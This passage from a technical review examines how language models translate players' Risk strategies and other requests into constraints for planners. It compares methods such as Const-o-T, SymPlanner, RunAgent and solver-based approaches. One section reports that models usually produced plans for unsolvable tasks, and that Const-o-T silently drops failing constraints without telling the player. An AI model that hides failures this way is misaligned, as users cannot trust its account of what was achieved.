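In these tasks, programs can still test whether the model's answer has the required fields, whether the design code runs and, in arithmetic, whether an equation is worked out correctly. But "pencils = 10 × 12" is correct arithmetic based on a wrong reading of the problem about cartons, and detecting that error requires understanding the question. "Machine-checkable" there means that a machine gives a verdict, which may not follow from a fixed rule.

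A fallible checker can accept a bad step, which breaks the guarantee, or reject a good one, which causes over-pruning. The chance of at least one error grows with the length of the plan. If a checker were right 95% of the time on each step and its errors were independent, it would judge all seven steps of a solution correctly only about 70% of the time.

Alamdari and colleagues tested a system in which the language model only labels events, such as whether a package has arrived, and a program applies the temporal rules to those labels. They compared this with language models that read the whole log and looked for violations themselves. The logs came from agents delivering packages, cooking in a text game and carrying out simple science experiments. Small models that only labelled events did as well as or better than leading models that judged the whole log. In controlled tests, the models'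 reasoning about sequences became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and the number of rules grew.

The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the researchers produced the correct answers by running the same program on perfect labels. This is fair for the logic, which has exact answers, but it means that only labelling mistakes could count against their system. Their proof that the program's verdicts are sound also assumes that the labeller never errs or misses a relevant event. Having the program handle the logic reduces what the language model can get wrong, but labelling errors can still make the verdict wrong.

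SEM-CTRL and SymPlanner avoid this problem in Blocksworld because a program can represent the whole task, but someone has to write that program first. For SEM-CTRL, this takes a grammar and a set of logical rules. Writing them requires knowledge of the task and a specialised programming language, although language models can draft some of the rules. When Albinhassan and colleagues used SEM-CTRL to extract information from ordinary text, they had no such rules for the text's meaning, so it could guarantee that the output was in the right format but not that the extracted information was correct.

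## Does the constraint say what the person meant?

If the model misreads the paragraph in which the player described the strategy, a checker that works perfectly will still enforce the wrong constraint on the planner, because it doesn't compare the constraint with that paragraph.

Users can leave out part of what they mean before the model does anything. *Position* (2026), which argues against replacing formal languages entirely with natural language, distinguishes the constraints a user states from implicit constraints, which the user intends but doesn't state. A translator can write down the stated constraints but has to guess the implicit ones.

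### The Commander's Intent study

Before Const-o-T, Tambwekar and colleagues measured how well people and machines make this translation. The 230 people they recruited online wrote 1,053 strategies averaging 99 words. After placing their troops, participants filled in a form, rating six goals, such as "maximize battles", and choosing up to eight constraints from the templates. They then described the strategy in prose. The translator had to recover the form's answers, which were treated as correct, from that description.

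The researchers held back 30 strategies for a test. They asked 114 new participants to translate three each, and kept 270 responses after removing inadequate ones. They also tested the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and a small language model they had trained on strategies from the same collection. For each goal, the person or model had to choose the correct one of five bands on the rating scale.

| Translator | Constraints right, out of 8 | Goals right, out of 6 |
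|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 5.53 | 2.76 |
| People | 4.28 | 1.87 |
| ChatGPT | 3.80 | 2.10 |

Goals were harder for all three. Picking bands at random would get 1.2 goals right on average, so people did only slightly better than chance. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that players used the scale differently, so a rating of 60 from one might mean the same as 90 from another.

The constraint scores are probably inflated. Players filled an average of 5.62 of the eight constraint slots. When the researchers explain how to compare two lists, they count a slot that is empty in both as correct. If the final scores follow that rule, a translator who returned a blank form would average about 2.4 out of 8.

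The translators also saw where the player had put the troops, which an ordinary planner would not. Players wrote the prose after choosing from the templates and were encouraged to mention their choices, so they may have borrowed the form's wording, as Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge. A player who had never seen the form would probably write something harder to translate.

The small model may have outscored people without reading more carefully, because it had learned from hundreds of completed forms how players tend to answer, for example that many rate "maximize battles" highly. The human translators had a tutorial and one worked example. ChatGPT's score is weak evidence about current models, but the problems with the answer key would affect any translator.

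### Is there one right translation?

On average, human translators matched the player's form on just over half of the constraint slots. Some translators may have been careless or new to Risk, but the player's prose can also fit more than one constraint. "I want to spread out", for example, fits both "at least 2 continents" and "at least 3". Only the option the player chose counts as correct, so even an ideal reader would lose marks.

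The study did not report how often translators agreed, which would have helped to separate these explanations. If most translators chose the same constraint and the player had chosen a different one, the prose probably failed to express what the player meant. If translators gave many different answers, the prose may have been ambiguous, or the translators may have been guessing.

Some players mentioned a constraint in their prose but left it off the form, or did the reverse. The researchers edited those responses so that the prose and the form matched, which makes the published strategies somewhat easier to translate than the originals.

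It may be hard to infer a player's troop placement from their prose, as two players who favoured Red show. One called Red a good base for defence and put 7 troops on Red_B and 7 on Red_C. The other wrote that Red "would be the place to go" because it gave quick access to everyone, but put only 2 troops there and spread the other 12 over six territories elsewhere. For the second player, Const-o-T generated constraints of 7 troops on Red_B and 7 on Red_C, which matched the first player's placement exactly but were far from the second's.

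There may well be a right translation for each player, in the sense that the player would recognise it, but that doesn't mean anyone can work it out from the paragraph alone.

### How often Const-o-T names the right territories

Const-o-T translates the same collection of strategies, but the model has to predict the placements rather than choose templates with the placements in view. Its scores are therefore not comparable with the 5.53 out of 8 above.

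Alrashedy and colleagues compared the territories named in the extracted constraints with those the players had chosen. Nearly one in five of the named territories was wrong (precision 0.82), and the constraints missed nearly one in five of the territories that players wanted (recall 0.81).

A plan needs both. The player who called Yellow a "get away" used five territories, and Const-o-T named only Yellow_D. Precision for that plan is perfect, because the player did use Yellow_D, but recall is only 0.2. Since both measures concern territories, a constraint with the right territory and the wrong number of troops can still count as correct. (Alrashedy and colleagues separately falsified some troop numbers on purpose to see how much such errors matter.)

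The more constraints a plan has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Suppose each named territory has an 82% chance of being right, independently of the others. A plan with three constraints would then name only correct territories 55% of the time (0.82³), and a plan with five would do so 37% of the time (0.82⁵). Real errors are probably not independent, since one vague paragraph can spoil several constraints, so more plans would be entirely right than these figures suggest, and the faulty ones would contain more errors each.

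Alrashedy and colleagues inspected 100 random examples and attributed most errors to ambiguous descriptions or goals that players had not fully specified. That is plausible given how people performed in the earlier study, but one of their own examples shows that blaming the description can understate the model's errors.

### Would a reader notice?

Alrashedy and colleagues describe three ways the translation fails in Risk. The table gives an example of each, with the number of troops written after each territory's name.

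| Failure | Player's placement | Const-o-T's placement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong territory | Purple_B 5, Purple_C 5, Purple_D 4 | Purple_A 6, Red_B 5, Green_B 3 |
| Constraint too narrow | Blue_B 3, Blue_D 2, Green_B 3, Purple_B 3, Yellow_D 3 | Yellow_D 14 |
| Vague input | Purple_A 4, Red_B 5, Blue_C 5 | Purple_A 5, Red_C 4, Blue_A 5 |

They give the placements for these cases but not the intents, so the intents below are invented.

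The player wanted to drive an opponent off Purple_E and then move on to Red_B, but Const-o-T put 5 troops on Red_B at the start. The intent might be "Establish a foothold in Red" and the constraint "Place 5 troops on Red_B." The player would probably object, having meant to begin in Purple. Someone else might not, because the intent and the constraint agree with each other and the player's paragraph does mention Red_B.

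The player may also have misread the map. According to the Risk prompt, the only direct route between the two territories runs from Red_B to Purple_E, so troops on Purple_E could not make the move the player described. Troops on Red_B could attack Purple_E, so Const-o-T's choice is more reasonable than it looks, but a faithful translation would have kept the player's mistake.

**Constraint too narrow.** The intent "Hold Yellow as a base for reaching the rest of the board" would be a fair summary of what the Yellow player wrote, and the constraint "Place 14 troops on Yellow_D" appears to carry it out. Even the player might approve the intent if they read it alone. The number 14 reveals the problem only to someone who knows that the player also wanted troops in Green, Blue and Purple. The paragraph mentions none of those three continents, so another reader would have little reason to object.

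The player wanted one territory in each of three continents, with a chance to attack Purple from two different continents. This description is imprecise, but the connections listed in the prompt narrow the choice considerably. Red_B is the only territory in Red with a direct route into Purple, and Blue_C is the only one in Blue. The player chose both. Const-o-T also chose one territory in each of the player's three continents, but it picked Red_C and Blue_A, neither of which leads directly to Purple.

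Here the paragraph contained more information than the model used. An intent such as "Hold Blue_A to threaten Purple from a second continent" would sound right and match the player's words, so a reader would have to follow the arrows on the map to spot the error.

In all three cases, the intent can be a reasonable summary of the paragraph while the constraint is wrong, so a person who reads only the intents could approve each plan. The player who wrote the strategy would probably notice the first two errors by also checking the constraints, but noticing the third also requires knowledge of the map.

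### When the meaning is clear

Ambiguity can't explain every bad translation. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested models on requirements for which they had written correct formal versions. Their benchmark, CoPE, adds one plain-language constraint to standard planning problems. In one example, the task is to reverse the order of a red block and the blue block under it, with a yellow block nearby. The usual plan takes four actions. The added constraint requires the planner to move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one, which increases the plan to six actions.

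The researchers tested each model in two ways. In one, the model wrote the plan directly. In the other, it wrote a formal description of the problem in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and a conventional planning program then searched for the plan. The table shows the percentage of correct plans on 100 Blocksworld problems.

| Model and method | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
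|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, plan | 98 | 59 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, PDDL | 97 | 60 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, PDDL edited to add the constraint | 97 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-R1, plan | 91 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, PDDL | 69 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1, PDDL edited to add the constraint | 75 | 42 |

The PDDL results are the most directly relevant to intent-constraint pairs, because the planning program searches for the plan and the model only has to translate. Gemini-3-Flash translated the ordinary problems almost perfectly, but adding one sentence lowered its score by 37 points. When Huang and colleagues let it correct errors that the software reported, its score stayed at 60, apparently because it had written valid PDDL that meant the wrong thing.

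Even a simple ban takes several changes to express. For "Do not stack block1 on top of block2", the correct version adds a new kind of fact for forbidden pairs, records this pair as forbidden, and makes the stacking action check whether a pair is forbidden. A model that omits the last change records the ban but doesn't enforce it.

Gemini-3-Flash did better when it wrote the ordinary problem first and then edited it to add the constraint. This suggests that handling the constraint separately can help, though DeepSeek-R1 gained only 2 points and some models got worse. When the researchers replaced the familiar names in Blocksworld with meaningless labels, Gemini-3-Flash's PDDL score was 100% without constraints. With a constraint, it was 31%, or 55% when the model added the constraint by editing.

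These scores could be slightly too high, since a plan can satisfy a constraint by luck when the PDDL leaves it out. Huang and colleagues found no such case among the 20 they inspected, but even if one in twenty were like this, a sample that small could easily contain none.

Const-o-T avoids much of this difficulty in Risk by using a very simple grammar. A model can hardly get the form of "Place 7 troops on Red_B" wrong. But the model has to replace a condition such as "spread over three continents" with particular territories the player never named. A richer language could express the player's condition directly, though it would give the model more ways to write it incorrectly.

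Translation can be very reliable when the wording is regular. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had models build each formal problem through a planning program that rejected entries inconsistent with the task's rules. On 2,550 problems, Qwen 3.5 made 6 inaccurate translations and GPT-OSS made 15. When the models wrote the PDDL themselves, their error rates were 7.1% and 5.5%. But the descriptions followed fixed templates, and Saraiva and Kirste say the approach still needs testing on real user language, which contains ambiguities and omissions.

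Four of Qwen's six inaccurate translations still led to valid plans, so a valid plan does not prove that the model understood the request.

Less regular requirements still cause errors. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current models translate most requirements well but struggle with a rule that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The formulas often covered only one of the two roles. If the formula leaves out the listeners, a checker will allow them to talk, even though the accompanying sentence states the whole rule.

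*ReasonSTL* (2026) examined 75 errors that GPT-5.4 made when translating requirements about measurements that change over time into constraints. In 40% of them, the model misused temporal logic, often by treating a phrase like "rises above" as a sudden event when the requirement only set a threshold. About 35% involved numbers or units, and both kinds of error produce constraints that look precise.

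### Checking the translation and keeping alternatives

One way to catch such errors is to translate the constraint back into English and compare it with the original request. In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), a language model does the translation and a second step scores the match. If the score is too low, the system withholds the formula. In one published example, the back-translation scored 95 out of 100 for logic but only 40 for time limits, and the system rejected it.

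This could expose the missing half of the rule about phone calls. It would be less useful for the Yellow player, because "Place 14 troops on Yellow_D" is consistent with everything in the paragraph. The judge can also be wrong. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) found that the strongest proprietary models were the worst judges of translations, because they rejected too many faithful paraphrases.

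A sentence with two valid readings needs a different remedy. If someone tells a robot to visit B and then C "while avoiding A", the ban might cover the whole trip or only the second part. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes keeping both readings instead of choosing one during translation. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* found that models frequently merged two readings into one formula or returned only one.

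Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025), in *Planning in the Dark*, apply the same idea to whole planning problems. They ask several copies of a language model to write formal rules for each action, stating what it requires and what it changes. They combine the versions into many possible sets of rules. A sentence encoder, which represents texts as vectors so that a program can compare their meanings, discards versions that seem far in meaning from the description. A planning program finds a plan for each remaining set that allows one, and the system ranks the plans by how closely their rules match the description.

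In a book-shelving task, some sets of rules allowed any book to go on top of any other, while others required both books to belong to the same category. Both are sensible ways to tidy a library, but they lead to different plans. A user who sees both can choose between them, whereas Const-o-T produces only one list of pairs. An interface could also let the user mark which constraints are firm and which are preferences.

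Vaguer descriptions produced more alternatives. With ten copies of the model and no filtering, the number of rule sets that led to a plan rose from 3,419 for detailed descriptions to 8,039 for descriptions by people with no training in formal planning. These counts overstate the number of different meanings because small variations multiply. For example, five versions of each of four actions give 625 sets. Some variations will also be mistakes that happen to allow a plan. In one comparison, filtering cut the total number of combinations from 31,483 to 1,051 and raised the share that allowed a plan from 10.9% to 23.0%.

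Ranking by similarity to the description helps remove poor translations, but it can't show which of two good readings the user had in mind. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn had four planning experts rank plans by feasibility, and their system's plans ranked above those a language model wrote directly. This ranking didn't measure whether the plans matched what the writer of the description wanted.

In one dungeon task, the experts preferred the language model's plans, in which the character picked up a sword. The planning program had left the sword out because the problem didn't require it. Experienced players like to be prepared, but nobody had written that down, so offering more interpretations of the description would probably not have produced the plan the experts liked.

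## Are the plans better than those made by other methods?

In Risk, tree search with intent-constraint pairs matches players' own troop placements more closely than any method Alrashedy and colleagues compared it with. It beats plain tree search by a wide margin, but with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 it only slightly beats chain of thought, which takes much less compute.

Each method reads one of the 1,053 strategies that Tambwekar and colleagues collected and plans the opening placement. A plan counts as better if its placement is closer to the player's. Nobody plays out the game, so the score doesn't measure which plan would win.

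### Earth mover's distance

The score is earth mover's distance (EMD), the fewest steps troops must move to turn the planner's placement into the player's, divided by the number of troops. Suppose a player puts 7 troops on Red_B and 7 on Red_C, and a planner puts 10 on Red_B and 4 on Red_C. Three troops must move from Red_B to Red_C. If the territories are one step apart, the total is 3 steps and the EMD is 3/14 = 0.21. If the planner had instead put those 3 troops on a territory three steps from Red_C, the total would be 9 steps and the EMD would be 9/14 = 0.64.

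With more territories there are many ways to move the troops, and EMD uses the cheapest:

EMD = min ( Σ *f*ᵢⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ / Σ *f*ᵢⱼ )

Here *f*ᵢⱼ is the number of troops that move from territory *i* to territory *j*, and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Troops that stay in place count as moving a distance of zero.

EMD penalises a wrong territory less when it is close to the right one, which a count of errors can't do. But territories that are close on the map can have different uses. The player who wanted to threaten Purple from two continents chose Red_B, which leads into Purple, and Const-o-T chose Red_C, which doesn't. If the two are neighbours, this error adds little to the EMD, even though it defeats the purpose of the placement.

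### Results in Risk

The table gives the average EMD for six models. Lower is better.

| Planning method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Haiku | DeepSeek-R1 | LLaMA 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Chain of thought | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Pairs without search | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
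| Plain tree search | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Search with chain of thought | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Search with pairs | **0.51** | **0.54** | **0.59** | **0.55** | **0.59** | **0.57** |

Search with pairs has the best score for every model. With GPT-4.1, it beats plain search by 0.25 but chain of thought by only 0.03. With GPT-5.2, it beats chain of thought by 0.02. If the published scores count map steps as in the example above, a difference of 0.03 is equivalent to one of the 14 troops moving less than half a step.

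Plain search is a weak baseline, because it did worse than a direct prompt with all six models. The scoring function probably explains much of this. It rewards general aims, such as occupying many territories, which doesn't suit a player who wants to hold only two. Constraints keep the search close to the player's strategy, so much of the large gain over plain search comes from correcting a problem that the search introduced.

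Without search, the pairs never scored better than a direct prompt either. Only pairs combined with search did, which is somewhat surprising, since exact constraints leave no alternatives to search through. With GPT-4.1, the scores with and without search differ by 0.09, so the search must change a fair number of plans.

The gains over methods without search also vary by model. With DeepSeek-R1, search with pairs beat the best of them by 0.14. With GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 0.01 higher than a prompt that gave the model templates for its constraints.

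Alrashedy and colleagues report that, with GPT-4.1, the choice among the three search methods has a statistically significant effect on scores but explains less than 5% of their variation. They test the search methods against one another and the prompting methods against one another, so they don't test the gap between 0.51 and 0.54. Their figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.53 for individual scores under the search methods. If chain of thought has a similar spread, a gap of 0.03 with 1,053 examples per method is about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Comparing the methods strategy by strategy might give a clearer answer, since both planned from the same paragraphs.

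### Design code, mathematics and science

The other tests have known answers, so a model's opinion of its own steps does not affect the final score. For design code, each method wrote programs for 200 objects from a novice's description. One measure is the share of programs that produced a valid object. The other is Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point on either object lies from the nearest point on the other. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, Math-500 harder mathematics, and GPQA multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. These are the results with GPT-4.1:

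| Method | Median distance | Valid objects | GSM8K | Math-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.15 | 92.0% | 95.1% | 79.2% | 65.9% |
| Pairs without search | 0.16 | 94.5% | 96.1% | 79.2% | 64.1% |
| Plain tree search | 0.13 | 94.5% | 95.0% | 82.2% | 65.1% |
| Search with chain of thought | 0.16 | 93.0% | 95.1% | 80.2% | 67.1% |
| Search with pairs | **0.12** | **95.5%** | **96.2%** | **83.1%** | **70.2%** |

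Search with pairs ranks first in every column, but several of its leads are small. It beat plain search by two valid objects out of 200 designs, and by four or five problems out of 500 on Math-500. On GSM8K, adding search to the pairs raised the number of problems solved by about one in a thousand.

The largest improvement is on GPQA, 4.3 points over chain of thought and 3.1 over search with chain of thought. With LLaMA 3, the score rises from 36.3% for chain of thought to 52.0%, but search with chain of thought reached 50.5%, so nearly all of that gain came from searching. LLaMA 3 also produced more valid designs with tree of thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and has the model rate them, than with search and pairs (94.0% against 92.0%).

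The strongest current models have largely solved these tests (GSM8K, Math-500 and GPQA), so a planning method can add little. The pairs helped weaker models a little in 2025, but we can't assume the same for newer ones. The GPT-5.2 result in Risk is more relevant, because no model in that comparison came close to matching the players perfectly.

### The first version used different measures

In the first version of the paper, Alrashedy and colleagues scored the Risk plans by accuracy and F1 instead of EMD. Accuracy is the share of placements predicted correctly. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

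F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 F1 | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 81% | **0.79** | 67% | 0.64 |
| Pairs without search | 83% | 0.76 | 78% | 0.67 |
| Plain tree search | 84% | 0.71 | 79% | 0.61 |
| Search with chain of thought | 84% | 0.70 | **82%** | 0.59 |
| Search with pairs | **86%** | 0.78 | 77% | **0.70** |

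The ranking depends on the measure. With GPT-4, search with pairs had the highest accuracy, but chain of thought had a slightly higher F1. With DeepSeek-R1, search with chain of thought had higher accuracy than search with pairs (82% against 77%) but a lower F1 (0.59 against 0.70). In the revised paper, the pairs did much better on EMD with the same model (0.59 against 1.01, where lower is better).

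An accuracy of 82% alongside an F1 of 0.59 would make sense if territories left empty by both the player and the planner counted as correct in the accuracy score. The map has 21 territories and players use only a few, so this could raise accuracy a lot. F1 and EMD are better measures of whether the troops went where the player wanted them. They provide strong evidence for pairs over other kinds of search, but only weak evidence for pairs over chain of thought with a GPT model.

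For every method that appears in both versions of the paper, the revised version's GSM8K scores for GPT-4.1 are identical to the first version's scores for GPT-4. This means that not all of the revised version's results come from new runs.

### How long the search takes

The first version reports that search with GPT-4 took an average of 29.9 seconds per Risk example with pairs, 20.9 seconds for plain search and 53.7 seconds with chain of thought. The pairs add 43% to plain search time, while chain of thought more than doubles it. The revised figures for GPT-4.1 are closer together, at 27.6 seconds with pairs, 20.9 for plain search and 37.0 with chain of thought.

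Alrashedy and colleagues say their method converges faster, but this is true only in comparison with search that uses chain of thought. They time the three searches but not chain of thought alone, which should be far quicker because it writes one answer instead of proposing and scoring actions over several rounds. For someone using GPT-4.1, the choice is between a single chain-of-thought answer that scores 0.54 and a search that takes almost half a minute and scores 0.51.

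On the 100 examples described earlier, checking constraints during the search was faster and more accurate than checking them afterwards. But its EMD of 0.75 is far worse than the 0.51 in the main result, and about as bad as plain search with GPT-4.1. Its time of 9.8 seconds is also about a third of the main result's 27.6. A random sample of 100 strategies would be unlikely to shift the average that much, so the experiment probably used a different model or settings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The comparison supports early checking within that set-up, but is weaker evidence about how much early checking contributes to the main result.

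### Is it the constraints or the length of the plan?

The number of constraints also sets the number of search rounds, which allows a rival explanation. A player who uses two territories needs a plan with two placements. If the model extracts two pairs, the search runs for two rounds and tends to produce a plan of about the right length, even if the constraints give little information about where the troops should go.

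The first version provides some support for this. With GPT-4, 46.8% of the plans from search with pairs had the same number of placements as the player's, 44.2% were longer and 9% were shorter. Plain search and search with chain of thought each produced overlong plans more than 55% of the time. Overlong plans spread the troops over territories the player never chose, which makes every measure worse.

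The 150-example ablation in that version gives more support. When Alrashedy and colleagues capped the search tree's depth at the number of constraints, accuracy rose from 82% to 87% and F1 from 0.72 to 0.78. On the whole collection, the full method beat plain search by 2 percentage points in accuracy and 0.07 in F1. The samples differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the cap alone had about as large an effect as the full method's lead over plain search.

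The content of the constraints seems to matter too. In the same ablation, accuracy rose from 76% when the model could ignore a constraint to 87% with hard enforcement, and F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.78. Length doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the model saw the constraints in both cases. But it had more attempts under enforcement, which may have helped.

Removing both intents and constraints from the full method worsened EMD from 0.51 to 0.79, but it also removed the information about plan length. A direct test would give plain search the number of placements to make and nothing else. If its EMD then fell from 0.76 to near 0.51, most of the benefit would come from length, whereas an EMD well above 0.51 would point to the constraints. Neither ablation in the first version does this, so the share of Const-o-T's advantage that comes from plan length remains unknown.

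### Translating the problem for a solver

A planner can pass constraints to a solver, a program designed for constrained problems, instead of using them to guide a search. In LLMFP, a method by Yilun Hao and colleagues, a language model translates a request into a formal optimisation problem, with variables, constraints and a quantity to maximise or minimise. An external solver then finds the answer.

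In the revised Risk tests, Alrashedy and colleagues report an EMD of 0.81 for LLMFP with GPT-4.1 and 1.08 with GPT-5.2. LLMFP had the worst score of any method with five of the six models. A solver finds the best answer to the problem it receives, and the hard part in Risk is writing down what the player wants. If the model gives too much weight to occupying territory, the solver will optimize for the wrong goal. The poor scores therefore don't mean that solvers plan badly in general.

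The researchers also built their own solver method with OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software. A small GPT model reads the strategy and selects the constraints that apply. The software then finds the placements that satisfy all of them. If there are none, it keeps the largest set of constraints that can be met together. It then picks the placement with the highest weighted total on the six strategic goals, using weights the language model inferred from the player's paragraph.

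This method reached 62.8% accuracy and an F1 of 0.57, compared with 86% and 0.78 for search with pairs on GPT-4. The smaller model may explain part of the gap. The method also relies on goal weights, and in the study by Tambwekar and colleagues, even human readers were only slightly better than chance at inferring players' goals. When the constraints are loose enough to allow thousands of placements, the plan depends on those uncertain weights.

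Unlike Const-o-T, a solver considers all the constraints together, so it would detect that two placements of 8 exceed a total of 14. Alrashedy and colleagues object that someone has to build a new formal model for each domain. That is a drawback, but their own method also needs a checker for each domain, and uses a less reliable one where nobody has written the rules.

### Scoring actions by feasibility

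Robotics researchers faced the same problem earlier, because a language model can suggest a helpful-sounding action that the robot can't perform. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026) describes how the robot planner SayCan combined the likelihood that a language model gave to an action with an estimate of how feasible the action was. For example, if a robot had to clean up a spill in a room without a vacuum cleaner, the language model might rate "use the vacuum cleaner" as likely, but SayCan would rank "find a sponge" higher because the robot could do it.

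Scoring handles uncertainty better than filtering. If the robot has an estimated 60% chance of reaching the sponge, the action gets a moderate score, whereas a filter has to accept or reject it. But a high enough rating from the language model can outweigh a low score, so scoring suits practical difficulties better than it suits rules that the planner must never break.

*GUIDER 2.0* uses a filter to create training data. The filter accepts a language model's choice only if the simulator lists it as possible at that moment and it is the requested kind of event. A separate planner then checks the robot's movement for collisions.

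### Learning from a verifier

A filter removes illegal actions but doesn't identify which legal ones lead towards the goal. Tree of thoughts relies on the language model to judge this, and its judgements can be unreliable. Shao, You and colleagues show this in *Breaking the Self-Evaluation Barrier* with the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With tree of thoughts, DeepSeek-V3 solved 86% of the puzzles, but 36% when the target was changed to 28. They suggest that the model had been trained on many online examples of the original game and had not learned to look ahead in general.

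Their own method, Reinforced Neuro-Symbolic Planning (RNSP), uses a program both to filter actions and to learn the value of partial plans. At each step, the language model proposes several actions and the program discards the illegal ones. When a plan ends, the program tests each goal separately and passes the results back along the path. For a state *s* and a goal *p*, the update is:

*v*(*s*, *p*) ← max( *v*(*s*, *p*), result for *p* at the end of the path )

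The value of a partial plan is then the lowest of its values across all the goals. A plan that looks promising on cost but hopeless on one required item therefore gets a low value. This helps with conditions on the whole plan, which Const-o-T's constraints on single actions can't express.

The largest gain was on a knapsack task, in which the planner must choose ten coloured blocks with the highest total score while including certain colours. With DeepSeek-V3, RNSP found the best possible selection in 72% of cases, compared with 8% for tree of thoughts. An ordinary program could solve this task exactly by taking the best block of each required colour and filling the remaining places with the highest-scoring blocks left. The result shows that feedback makes a language model's search much better, but not that a language model is a better choice than an ordinary program for this task.

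On the number games, the benefit depended on the model. On the Game of 24, DeepSeek-V3 improved from 86% to 93%, but GPT-4o scored 77% with RNSP and 81% with tree of thoughts. GPT-4o also did worse with RNSP when the target was 28 or 30. RNSP learned its values from 100 practice problems for each number game, so even the favourable comparisons don't isolate the effect of checking.

### A rule-based overseer for a robot

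*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera et al., 2025) divides the work between a language model and a conventional planner. An engineer writes down what each robot action requires and what it changes. For a new task, the language model translates the request into a formal goal. The conventional planner takes over when the situation is clear enough for it to find a sequence of actions. Otherwise, the language model chooses the next action, and the engineer's rules block any action the robot can't carry out.

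This planner completed 99% of the 134 simulated household tasks in the ALFWorld test set. Albinhassan and colleagues reached 95.5% in the same simulation with rules and tree search. The combined planner also completed all ten real-world tasks given to a four-legged robot with an arm, while the language model alone completed 50% and the conventional planner alone 30%.

The test had only ten tasks, and the researchers designed it themselves to include ambiguous requests, which a conventional planner handles badly. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the language model could interpret requests the formal rules didn't cover, and the rules caught actions the model had wrongly treated as possible.

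The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld are weak evidence of how well Const-o-T could do in Risk, because the constraints in ALFWorld are an engineer's domain rules rather than strategy constraints that a model extracts from a player's paragraph.

### Checking each step of a written plan

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Const-o-T in that a language model writes the constraints. It starts with a plan in ordinary language and a description of the task. The model lists the conditions that a correct answer must meet, with one requirement in each. For a meeting, one condition might be that it lasts 30 minutes and another that it starts after 9:00. After each step, the system selects the relevant conditions and calls the model twice, first to explain whether the step breaks any of them and then to turn that explanation into a verdict. If the step fails, the system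 tries again with the explanation as feedback.

On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 58.3% of the time alone and 81.1% of the time with RunAgent. Without the constraint checks, the score fell to 75.4%, so the checks account for 5.7 of the 22.8 points gained. The rest came from other parts of the system, such as running code for calculations and carrying out the plan one step at a time. The true success rate is somewhat higher, because 51 of the 188 answers marked wrong were valid alternatives.

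GPT-4o's score fell from 58.3% to 46.9% when it had to write a plan and follow it unaided. Srivastava and colleagues think the instruction to follow a plan distracted the model from solving the problem. Any method that adds structure to a model's reasoning could have the same problem. The drop is consistent with the Risk results, in which pairs without search did no better than a direct prompt.

RunAgent's checks don't guarantee a correct plan, because a language model both writes the conditions and judges whether they are met. When a step has failed too many times, the system accepts a final answer without checking it. The choice of model can also matter more than the system built around it. On trip planning, RunAgent raised GPT-4o's score from 3.1% to 14.7%, but the older Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 34.8% on its own.

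### Tests of planning in 2026

The October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, which checked plans against hidden formal models, also compared six ways of prompting for a complete plan. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's success on solvable tasks from 57.5% to 77.5%. Tree of thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt and lowered success for three of the four models.

With only 40 solvable tasks, none of the differences from direct prompting was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the weak result for tree of thoughts agrees with the Risk tests, where searching without good constraints also did worse than asking the model once.

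The choice of model affected success more than the choice of prompting method. The models' average success rates across the six methods ranged from 17% to 61%, while the methods' averages across the models ranged from 28% to 48%.

Adding a critic didn't help the agents that acted step by step. A second call to the same model reviewed each proposed action and could reject it. Impossible actions still ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. The critic was given the same history as the agent and couldn't inspect the world. Const-o-T's rule-based checker in Risk doesn't have this weakness, but its model-based validators for designs and arithmetic might.

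The same study included tasks with no solution. The models recognised these in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%) and usually produced a plan anyway. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. Similarly, when a constraint fails Const-o-T's tests, the system drops it and carries on with the rest of the plan without telling the player that part of the strategy can't work.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 models and deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. Their results are informative about prompting methods for that generation, but provide little evidence about what current models can do.

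*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026) tested four newer models in full games of Risk, which a player won by being the first to control 65% of the territories. Each model had 90 seconds to plan a turn and another 90 to carry it out, and the game software helped all of them keep to legal moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of 32 games, GPT-5.1 won 6, Claude Opus 4.7 won 4 and Kimi K2.6 won 2.

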